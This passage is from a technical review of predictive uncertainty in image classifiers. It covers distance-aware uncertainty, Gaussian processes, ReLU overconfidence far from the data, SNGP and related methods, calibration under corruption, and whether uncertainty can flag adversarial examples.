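Any amount of training data provides information about only the first part. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. They treat the problem as a game against an opponent who must choose labels consistent with the training data inside the domain but may choose any labels outside it.

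At any point outside, the opponent does best to choose the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. With K classes, that probability is at most 1/K, so the worst-case log loss is at least ln K. Only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum. With ten classes, and the remaining probability shared equally among the other nine:

| Prediction outside the domain | Loss if the top class is correct | Worst-case loss |
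|---|---|---|
| 99% for one class | 0.01 | 6.8 |
| 50% for one class | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 10% for every class | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The opponent can choose separately at every point, so predicting uniformly at each one also minimises the worst-case total outside the domain. Inside it, the classifier keeps what it has learned. Liu and colleagues prove this for a broad family of scoring rules, which includes the log loss and the Brier score (the sum of squared errors in the probabilities). The best prediction is

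learned prediction × P(inside) + uniform prediction × P(outside).

Suppose the learned prediction gives a class a 99 percent probability, and the class has a 10 percent probability if the input is outside the domain. If the input has a 50 percent chance of being inside the domain, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 54.5 percent.

The uniform prediction is deliberately cautious. Liu and colleagues note that it assumes labels are chosen adversarially and all classes are semantically distinct. These assumptions fail when a classifier trained on ordinary trucks but no pickups is shown a pickup truck, and favouring "truck" is then sensible.

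### From membership to distance

If a classifier could determine with certainty whether an input was inside or outside the training domain, the formula would give the learned prediction full weight for every input inside and return a uniform prediction for every input outside. A picture just outside the domain would get the same 10 percent per class as random noise. The learned prediction would get as much weight for a test photograph at a distance of 9.9 from its nearest training image as for one right next to a training image, as long as both were inside the domain.

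The argument for uncertainty that grows gradually also assumes that the classifier is unsure whether an input is inside the training domain, and that the probability of its being inside falls with distance. Liu and colleagues say that estimating this probability requires a good notion of distance. The assumption that the probability falls with distance is plausible for some metrics and false for others. By pixel distance, for example, a harmless one-pixel shift can move a photograph farther than an attack does.

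A limit on how fast the true function can change gives more direct support for uncertainty that grows with distance. Suppose the true function and the model agree at a training point, and each changes by at most L per unit of distance (Lipschitz continuity). At a new input a distance r away, each can have changed by at most Lr, so they can differ by at most 2Lr. Ataei and colleagues use this, plus a safety margin, as their simplest distance-aware bound.

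The bound suits smooth quantities better than class labels, which jump from one value to another. It is also of little use for catching attacks. A training image perturbed by 1.74 has a bound of 3.48L, while an ordinary new photograph 9.9 from its nearest training image has a bound of 19.8L. Uncertainty based on the bound would therefore be far higher for the ordinary photograph.

### How a Gaussian process becomes uncertain

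A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior placed directly on functions instead of on a network's weights. Before any data arrive, the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The widely used RBF (radial basis function) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²).

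The length-scale, l, sets how far the influence of a training point reaches. After one noise-free training point at distance r, the remaining variance of the function's value is

1 − k(x, x′)² = 1 − exp(−r²/l²).

The variance is 0 at the training point, 0.63 one length-scale away and 0.98 two length-scales away, and it levels off at 1, its value before any data are observed. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe the general case, in which uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only where there are data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that in methods with explicit priors over functions, the whole prediction returns to the prior far from the data. If the prior treats all classes alike, this is the uniform prediction that the minimax argument supports.

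Liu and colleagues call this model a classic example of distance awareness, but it doesn't fit their definition. If the training data form clusters at −3 and +3 and the length-scale is short, the model's variance is near 0 at the training points and near 1 at the midpoint, although the average distance to the training points is no larger there.

The variance of a Gaussian process also depends on training points other than the nearest one. With one noise-free point at −3, another at +3 and a length-scale of 3, the variance is 0.35 at 0 and 0.63 at 6, though both are 3 from the nearest training point. The variance is lower at 0 because two training points are close to it instead of one. This seems reasonable, and it suggests that the strict definition sets slightly the wrong requirement.

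### One length-scale for two jobs

To catch attacks on CIFAR-10 images, a Gaussian process would have to become uncertain within a distance of 1.74. To be useful, it would also have to stay fairly certain about new photographs, at a distance of about 9.9. The table applies the formula for a single training image at four length-scales:

| Length-scale l | Variance at distance 1.74 | Variance at distance 9.9 |
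|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 0.50 | over 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 30.5 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The first length-scale gives a perturbed training image half the maximum variance, but it makes the model completely uncertain about new photographs. The last keeps variance low enough to accept those photographs, but barely raises it for the perturbed image. No length-scale in between solves the problem, because variance always rises with distance and the new photograph is more than five times as far from the training data as the perturbed image. Even a length-scale that gives the perturbed image, at a distance of 1.74, a variance of just 0.10 gives the new photograph, at 9.9, a variance of 0.97.

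An attack on a new photograph is even harder to notice. A perpendicular perturbation raises the distance only from 9.9 to 10.05, which increases the variance from 0.625 to 0.636 when l = 10. No other length-scale produces a noticeably larger increase.

With many training images, the variance also falls along the directions in which those images differ from one another, so it depends on direction as well as distance. One could build this into a model with a length-scale of 30.5 for movement along the manifold and 2.09 for movement away from it. A new photograph 9.9 away along the manifold would then have a variance of 0.10, and the same photograph perturbed by 1.74 at a right angle to the manifold would have a variance of 0.55. Such a model could give low variance to new photographs and high variance to perturbed ones, but only if someone could specify which directions leave the manifold.

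*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, also takes direction into account. When data follow a trend, it proposes less epistemic uncertainty for an input that continues the trend than for one equally far away at a right angle to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the best metric for detecting foreign inputs depends on what those inputs are, which nobody knows during training. An attack makes this problem worse because the attacker can pick directions to which the metric is insensitive.

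### Calibration outside the training distribution

Good calibration doesn't require uncertainty to grow with distance from the training data, because it constrains a classifier's confidence only on average over the test distribution. D'Angelo and Henning point out that ordinary training controls a network's uncertainty only on the training distribution, unless the training includes unfamiliar inputs.

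Uncertainty that grows with distance can make calibration worse. Suppose a classifier gets 90 percent of test images right, both in the half nearest to the training data and in the farther half. If its confidence is 90 percent on the near half and 70 percent on the far half, it is underconfident by 20 points on the far half. For good calibration, confidence should fall with distance only as much as accuracy does.

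In their minimax argument, Liu and colleagues change the target by scoring predictions over the whole input space, but their overall score is still an average weighted by how often each input occurs. If one input in 1,000 comes from outside the domain, replacing a wrong answer at 99 percent confidence with the uniform prediction lowers the average log loss by (6.8 − 2.3)/1,000, or 0.0045. This gain is negligible if out-of-domain inputs turn up by accident. An attacker can raise the share of such inputs to 100 percent, so the case for caution is much stronger when attacks are possible.

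One can also try to make uncertainty grow with distance while keeping it calibrated. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) describes a method that widens calibrated prediction bounds as inputs move away from the training data manifold. In its experiments, the bounds maintained their coverage (the share of true answers that fall inside them) when the data shifted. The bounds fail on inputs that an attacker selects, so those results can't guarantee coverage there.

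### Extrapolating with a known rule

Distance from the data is a poor guide to what someone can know when they have learned a pattern that continues beyond the data. For example, someone who has learned that a pendulum swings once every two seconds can predict where it will be in an hour without any observations from near that time.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) built an example in which distance from the training data is a misleading guide to uncertainty. The target is sin(x² + y²), a wave that depends only on the distance r from the origin. They trained models on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2 and tested them on points with r between 2.2 and 4. A search through possible formulas recovered the exact rule from the training points. Because the sine repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, 56.3 percent of the distant test points fall at points in its cycle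 that the training data already covered.

On those points, the recovered formula was accurate to about 16 decimal places. An ensemble of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The points that periodicity settles were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. A detector that ranked points by distance would therefore tend to reject the wrong ones. A randomly chosen settled point has a 0.69 probability of being farther from the training data than a randomly chosen unsettled one. Ranking points by disagreement among the six networks was similarly misleading, with a corresponding probability of 0.67.

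The size of this effect depends on where the test range starts and stops. The settled points lie in two rings, with r from about 2.70 to 3.34 and from about 3.68 to 4. The ring next to the training data, up to 2.70, is unsettled, which is why nearer points are less likely to be settled. The split between settled and unsettled points also assumes only that the rule is periodic. For anyone who accepts the whole formula, every point is settled, whatever its distance.

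This objection and the minimax argument disagree about whether to accept the formula. The training data cover only 61 percent of one cycle of the sine, so they never show the wave repeating. Rocha and colleagues found the formula because their search included the sine among its building blocks and the data contained no noise. When they removed the sine, the best remaining formula fitted far worse. The opponent in the minimax game could choose a function that matches the sine on the training range and takes any values beyond it, and no data from that range would rule it out. Confident extrapolation is reasonable for someone who has grounds to exclude such functions.

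Photographs have no comparable formula, but people do have knowledge that extends past the training data. They know that a picture of a cat still shows a cat when it is darker than any training image. A classifier that became uncertain as pictures got darker would fail to use this knowledge.

### The role of the prior

Smith and Gal's detection argument relies on Bayesian uncertainty being high, in theory, far from the data. According to D'Angelo and Henning, whether this is true depends on the prior, even with exact Bayesian inference.

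Uncertainty does not have to grow with distance from the training data. Suppose a model allows only two hypotheses, g and h, which disagree at every input. Once the data show that g is correct, no uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the data. Uncertainty far from the data requires a prior under which many functions fit the training data but differ away from it. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel has such a prior.

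In networks with common designs, uncertainty may not grow with distance from the training data. Bayesian inference in a network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's design. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel for ReLU units, the standard kind, did not behave like a measure of distance. The prior variance also differed across inputs, so uncertainty did not start at the same level everywhere.

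They then applied an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. They deliberately compared the ordinary test digit with the highest uncertainty to the picture of clothing with the lowest, and the digit's uncertainty was much higher. This proves that the two groups' uncertainties overlap, but it doesn't show how often.

A designer can choose a prior that makes uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and the uncertainty from the two kernels looks much the same in two dimensions. The growth then comes from the designer's choice of prior, and the designer must also choose a length-scale. D'Angelo and Henning also expect an RBF kernel's variance to track the density of the data much less closely in high dimensions.

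Such a prior can also make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with two Gaussian processes:

| | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty away from the data | Rises | Does not track the data |
| Mean squared error on held-out data | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |

The log marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, and the difference of about 4.1 favours the periodic kernel by a factor of nearly 60. The error figures also favour the periodic kernel, although their ranges overlap. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalization and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict, because knowledge that narrows the set of plausible functions improves predictions but removes the disagreement between functions that is needed to detect such inputs.

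The conflict in this small example isn't universal, because a prior can be narrow about the changes people understand, such as lighting, and broad about everything else. Such a prior is much harder to write for images than for a periodic curve. Methods that encode a desired behaviour into a network's weights also need a list of the inputs where it should hold, as D'Angelo and Henning point out, and nobody can list every unfamiliar image.

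### Images that still show the original class

By definition, a person still sees the original class in an adversarial example, so an ideal classifier shown a perturbed cat would correctly answer "cat" with high confidence. With ten classes, answering "cat" at 99 percent gives a log loss of 0.01, while the uniform prediction gives 2.3. High uncertainty is therefore a mistake here, though a confident wrong answer would have a much higher loss.

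The minimax argument doesn't justify uncertainty in this case, because it assumes that nothing is known about the labels outside the training domain. Within a suitable perturbation budget, the label is known to be the same as that of the original image. If the opponent has to keep that label, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss at x + δ is the best prediction at x. This is hard to apply in practice because a classifier receives x + δ without being told what x was.

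A metric that reflects meaning leads to the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues want such a metric, and they want a network's internal features not to react too strongly to meaningless changes in pixels. Under this metric, a perturbed image of a cat is very close to the original, so a distance-aware classifier should be about as certain of one as of the other. The two images are also close in plain pixel distance. Under either metric, distance awareness requires robustness, which means giving the same answer with the same confidence before and after the perturbation. Higher uncertainty makes sense only under a metric that magnifies departures from the manifold, including those that people can't see.

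The best reply in defense of uncertainty is that existing classifiers are far from ideal. A classifier that always predicts with 99 percent confidence has a lower average log loss than the uniform prediction only if it is right more than about 66 percent of the time. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack is almost never right, so the uniform prediction would have a much lower loss. Uncertainty is therefore a fallback for classifiers that fail off the manifold, and the case for it weakens as classifiers become more robust.

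A second reply is that a security system may need to detect tampering even when the image's class is obvious. That is a reasonable aim, but a classifier's uncertainty is about what the image shows, not where it came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a related point, that a model can be confident about an input from a different source than its training data and uncertain about an unusual input from the same source.

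An attacker can also exploit abstention. If small perturbations reliably raise a classifier's uncertainty, an attacker who can no longer make it misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign can still make it abstain.

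## How trained networks' confidence changes away from the data

Ordinary training doesn't make a network less certain away from its training data. In the most common kind of network, confidence even tends towards 100 percent as an input moves farther away in almost any direction. Researchers have tried several remedies, including training on noise, averaging over many possible output layers, and output layers that respond to distance.

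### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit. It then turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. With two classes and a gap of g, it is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 88 percent when g is 2 and 99.995 percent when g is 10.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this gap grows without limit in almost every direction. Their theorem covers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise.

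Take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α, so that it moves along a straight ray from the origin. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and the logits are linear within each. The ray can't return to a region it has left, because a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. With only finitely many regions available, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every logit has the form

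f_k(αx) = αs_k + a_k,

where s_k and a_k are constants. The lead of the class with the largest slope s_k over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its probability tends to 1.

The proof requires only that no two classes tie for the largest slope, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. They also point out that temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't solve the problem, because the input only has to move farther to reach the same confidence.

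A network of radial basis functions behaves in the opposite way. Its logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), one for each training point x_i. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

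r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes and A = 100, every class has a probability between 9 and 11 percent beyond about 3.7 length-scales. Raising A to 10,000 extends this distance only to about 4.8 length-scales.

### Confidence on noise images

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so they can't be arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on random noise. They multiplied each noise image by a growing factor until the network was 99.9 percent confident, then clipped the values back to the valid range and checked whether confidence was still above 95 percent.

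They ran the same test on networks trained to be uncertain about noise. In this training method, called ACET, half of each batch consists of blurred noise images. For each noise image, the method searches within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 for the version on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to be less confident on it.

| Training images | Median factor, ordinary | Still confident after clipping, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Still confident after clipping, ACET |
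|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

At the median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, about 88 percent of the values exceed 1 before clipping, so the clipped image is mostly white with coloured specks. The ordinary network almost always classifies such an image as a frog, a ship or another of the ten classes with over 95 percent confidence. The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, which reach 99.9 percent confidence if the factor is large enough. Within the valid range of pixel values, though, ACET removes most of the overconfidence on three of the four datasets.

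The next table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of image. The middle column is for a simpler method that trains on the same noise but doesn't search around it:

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise without search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
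| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The ordinary network was only about 12 percentage points less confident about blurred noise than about CIFAR-10 test images, and it was more confident about the noise than about house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs. Training on noise lowered confidence on it to the minimum of 10 percent, but if the training left out the search, small changes to the noise restored almost full confidence. With or without the search, training on noise made no difference to confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images than like noise. ACET therefore makes the network uncertain about a particular kind of input, but not about everything outside the training data.

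ACET also lowered the average confidence on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.1 from 100 to 63.3 percent, although it had not trained on any. But confidence still distinguished them from ordinary test images no better than chance (AUC 0.512).

### Averaging over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the network's single trained set of weights with a normal distribution over weights and average the resulting predictions. They conclude that this corrects the overconfidence even if only the last layer's weights are treated this way.

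Suppose there are two classes, and r is the distance along a ray that has entered its final region. The features that feed into the last layer grow in proportion to r. The gap between the logits is a weighted sum of those features, so its mean and its standard deviation across the sampled weights both grow in proportion to r as well. For a gap with mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

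1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))).

If the mean m is 2r and the variance v is cr², the fraction m / √(1 + πv/8) tends to 2/√(πc/8) as r grows. Confidence therefore approaches a fixed limit, about 0.96 for c = 1 and about 0.73 for c = 10.

A 2021 follow-up by the same three researchers addresses the remaining overconfidence. It adds infinitely many extra ReLU features to the model in the form of a Gaussian process, whose variance grows as the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the prediction tends to 50 percent for each of the two classes. The table shows confidence when the mean gap is 2r:

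| Distance r | Single set of weights | Variance r² | Variance 10r² | Variance r³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | over 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

In the two middle columns, confidence approaches a limit below certainty but still rises with distance, so it isn't distance-aware. Whether that limit is low enough to be useful depends on how much the weights vary. The cubic variance gives the right behaviour in the limit, but an image can't move far enough to reach it. Confidence on photographs and their adversarial examples depends on the variance within a distance of about 2, which the limits don't describe.

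### How widely confident inputs spread

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they started from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, clipping any value that left the valid range, until the probability passed 90 percent. They repeated this up to a million times and computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, which measures how many directions they vary in.

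The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's confident region fills so much of the image space that every image lies close to it, and that this causes adversarial examples.

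The participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images spread over the 3,072 input dimensions. It differs between networks and depends on both the shape of the high-confidence region and the sampling method. It isn't the region's dimension in the strict sense. A network's output changes continuously, so if it gives an input 95 percent confidence, it gives over 90 percent to every input in some small ball around it. That ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is.

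Starting from noise does inflate the figure for ordinary networks. A million images of pure noise, with no adjustment at all, would have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

This is almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues measured. The same calculation for ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions gives about 130,800, and they report over 130,000 for an ordinary ImageNet network. Small adjustments to the starting noise are enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the final images are nearly identical to that noise.

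Starting from photographs would probably give a very different answer. The CIFAR-10 training images are about 19 apart on average, which implies a total variance of about 180. Adding a perturbation of length 1 to each image would increase that variance by less than 1 percent, and the participation ratio would stay close to that of the original photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, but they report only how far the images moved. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and varied between networks in much the same way.

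The search began from the same kind of noise for every network, so the starting noise can't explain why robust networks score so much lower. For the networks with the lowest ratios, the search moved the image by a squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two unrelated noise images. For those with the highest ratios, the squared distance was close to zero. Ordinary networks therefore have a confident input close to almost any noise image, and the most robust networks apparently don't.

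The 90 percent threshold may exaggerate the drop from 3,060 to 250, because robust networks are less confident in general. Ordinary networks often give test photographs 95 percent confidence or more, but robust networks typically give only 60 to 70 percent to those they classify correctly. The threshold therefore includes most photographs for an ordinary network and excludes most for a robust one.

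How the sampled images look is also evidence that the difference is real. Samples from ordinary networks look like noise. For a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (140 for horse, 133 for dog and 80 for deer) were recognisable as those animals. A network with 43 percent robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and none of its samples were recognisable.

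High dimension alone doesn't put confident regions close enough to explain adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues model a confident region as an ellipsoid and calculate its squared distance from a random point. This falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attack at 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74, and the smallest perturbation that fools an ordinary network averages 0.21.

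### SNGP

In an ordinary network, confidence depends on how far an input's features are from the boundary between classes. Liu and colleagues point out that this distance differs from distance from the training data, so the network will be confident about an input that is far from both the boundary and the data. Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much each layer can distort distances and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process.

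The limit on distortion is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which clearly different images get nearly the same features. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Suppose the correction never changes by more than a times the change in the input, where a is less than 1. The distance between two inputs after the block is then between 1 − a and 1 + a times the distance before it. After 12 blocks, the possible range is:

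| Limit a | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |

To enforce the limit, SNGP estimates after every training step how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector, and scales the weights down if the estimate is too high. A tight limit keeps the network from learning much, so Liu and colleagues tune it on held-out data. With a loose limit, such as a = 0.5, the guarantee is too weak to stop two different images from getting almost the same features, or to stop an attack from moving an image's features a long way. The guarantee also assumes that no layer is smaller than the input, but image networks shrink their inputs and lose information.

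The output layer computes 1,024 cosines of random combinations of the features and learns a weight for each. This layer approximates a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. Unlike ReLU features, cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit. As an input's features move away from those of the training images, the mean logits return to roughly zero and the variance rises to its maximum, which makes the prediction nearly uniform. Each image takes one pass through the network, compared with ten passes for an ensemble of ten networks.

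Liu and colleagues first tested SNGP on points in a plane, with two classes shaped like interlocking moons. They placed a third cluster, left out of training, well away from both. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks and a network with dropout both made confident predictions on the third cluster. Adding only the Gaussian process layer helped little, because the hidden layers could still map distant points close to the training data. When spectral normalization was added as well, uncertainty rose away from the data much as it does in an exact Gaussian process.

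On images, the limit on distortion made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues trained the same large network in several ways on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used its confidence to tell unfamiliar images from ordinary test images. The table gives the AUC:

| Method | CIFAR-10 network, SVHN images | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 network, SVHN images | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images |
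|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Distortion limit only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

On house numbers, the Gaussian process layer accounts for nearly all of SNGP's improvement over an ordinary network. Adding the distortion limit raised the score only from 0.835 to 0.846, which is less than the variation between training runs. This counts against the argument that a network must preserve distances before its output layer can respond to them usefully, although the limit may have been too loose to matter. The results on text fit the argument better. In a test with questions outside a chatbot's subject range, the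 AUC rose from 0.897 for an ordinary network to 0.922 with the distortion limit, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.969 with both.

SNGP's gains are also largest where they are least needed, on house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of similar subjects, SNGP did at most slightly better than an ordinary network and worse than an ensemble of ordinary networks. Adversarial examples are even closer to the training distribution than those photographs.

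### DUQ and DDU

The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues that described feature collapse also proposed DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which learns a central point for each class and bases its confidence on how close an image's features are to the nearest one. To prevent collapse, DUQ penalises the network during training if its output responds too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input.

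Liu and colleagues note that DUQ's output layer is hard to train with many classes, so they tested a version with their own Gaussian process layer. It did no better than an ordinary network at recognising house numbers, with an AUC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and 0.777 on CIFAR-100. They also found that the penalty can make training unstable. The original DUQ could perform differently.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the ordinary output layer and SNGP's limit on distortion. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. Low density under these distributions indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the ordinary output indicates aleatoric uncertainty. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 can have high density and high entropy, which distinguishes it from an unfamiliar image, which should have low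 density.

### Calibration on shifted images

A network that detects house numbers may still assign the wrong probabilities to photographs that are slightly blurred or noisy. Detection depends only on how a method ranks images by uncertainty, so halving every uncertainty would leave the AUC unchanged but could ruin calibration.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues established the usual test of calibration under such shifts by evaluating many methods on increasingly corrupted images. They found that good calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones, and that ensembles generally performed best as the corruption increased.

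Liu and colleagues followed the same approach. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on corrupted versions of three datasets:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, unaltered images | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary network, corrupted images | 15.3% | 25.8% | 10.3% |
| Distortion limit only, corrupted images | 15.0% | 26.8% | 7.4% |
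| Gaussian process layer only, corrupted images | 10.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| SNGP, corrupted images | 9.9% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks, corrupted images | 9.2% | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks, corrupted images | 4.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% |

Corruption reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.8 to 79.0 percent, and its confidence did not fall enough to match. SNGP was about as accurate, but its calibration error on corrupted images was a third lower. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was more than three-quarters lower. The Gaussian process layer again accounted for most of the improvement.

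Part of these gains may come from lowering confidence on all images rather than from distance awareness. Liu and colleagues tune the overall size of the Gaussian process layer's variance on held-out images, and they observe that this works much like temperature scaling. An ordinary network with a tuned temperature would be a fairer comparison. Combining several SNGP networks can make calibration worse. On unaltered ImageNet images, the calibration error was 1.3 percent for one SNGP network and 3.9 percent for an ensemble.

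Postels and colleagues (2022) compared methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass and found that they detect out-of-distribution images well but are poorly calibrated when the data shift gradually. They consider this a serious obstacle to practical use. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with that concern. Even with SNGP, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly six times as large on corrupted images as on unaltered ones.

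### Measuring how often uncertainty rises with distance

Good scores for detection and calibration don't establish that a model is distance-aware. Ataei and colleagues test for this directly with sampled distance awareness, the share of random inputs x at which uncertainty u doesn't fall as x moves directly away from the nearest reference point τ:

(gradient of u at x) · (x − τ) ≥ 0.

A model whose uncertainty had nothing to do with distance would score about 50 percent.

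They tested spline networks, which learn a flexible curve for each connection in place of a single weight. One task was to approximate a smooth function of two variables. The other was to locate faces in photographs, each reduced to 100 numbers. The corrected bounds in the table include the distance term that removes false matches between coordinates:

| Method | Two variables | Faces, 100 numbers |
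|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one layer | 44.9% | 52.1% |
| Ensemble, two layers | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Spline error bound, one layer | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Spline error bound, two layers | 87.3% | 95.7% |
| Corrected bound, one layer | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Corrected bound, two layers | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian process | 100.0% | 99.6% |

False matches become more numerous as dimensions are added, yet the uncorrected bound scored higher with 100 dimensions than with two. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an average over random inputs, so it can understate a failure that occurs only in small regions.

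The ensembles' uncertainty may be right despite their low scores. The reference points are a small selection of the training data, only five out of 1,000 in the two-variable task. The training points and test inputs were spread evenly over the same square, so a typical test input was about 0.06 from the nearest training point but about 0.9 from the nearest reference point. There would be no reason to expect an ensemble that had learned from all 1,000 points to become less certain away from those five. The corrected bound scores high largely because it includes the same distance that the test uses.

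The score also doesn't measure how much uncertainty rises. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 10, trained on a single image, would score 100 percent. But as calculated earlier, an attack at 8/255 on a new CIFAR-10 photograph would typically raise the process's variance only from 0.625 to 0.636.

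## Tests of uncertainty and distance as detectors of adversarial examples

Even if a model's uncertainty always rises with distance from the training data, it may rise too slowly to expose an attack. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) worked out how fast it would have to rise for a classifier to have no adversarial examples, then tested how close trained networks come to that ideal.

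### Two conditions for an ideal classifier

The proof covers two classes. It calls a prediction confident if one class has a probability above some threshold, such as 90 percent, and it counts only confident errors as adversarial examples. The ideal classifier is a Bayesian network that meets two conditions:

- It is certain of the right class for every training image, and for every altered version of a training image that keeps the same class, such as a shifted copy.
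- Outside a small ball around each of these images, its mutual information is above 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90-to-10 split.

Because the network's output changes continuously, a network that is certain about an image must also be at least 90 percent confident of the same class throughout some ball around it. The network is confident and right inside these balls. Outside all of them, its predictive entropy is at least as high as its mutual information, and therefore above 0.47 bits, so neither class can have a probability of 90 percent. The network therefore gives no input a confident wrong answer.

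The proof relies mostly on its conditions. The second comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires low confidence everywhere except next to images whose class the network has already learned. A classifier that rejected everything but its own training images would satisfy this condition. The first condition makes the result useful by extending the learned classes to new images.

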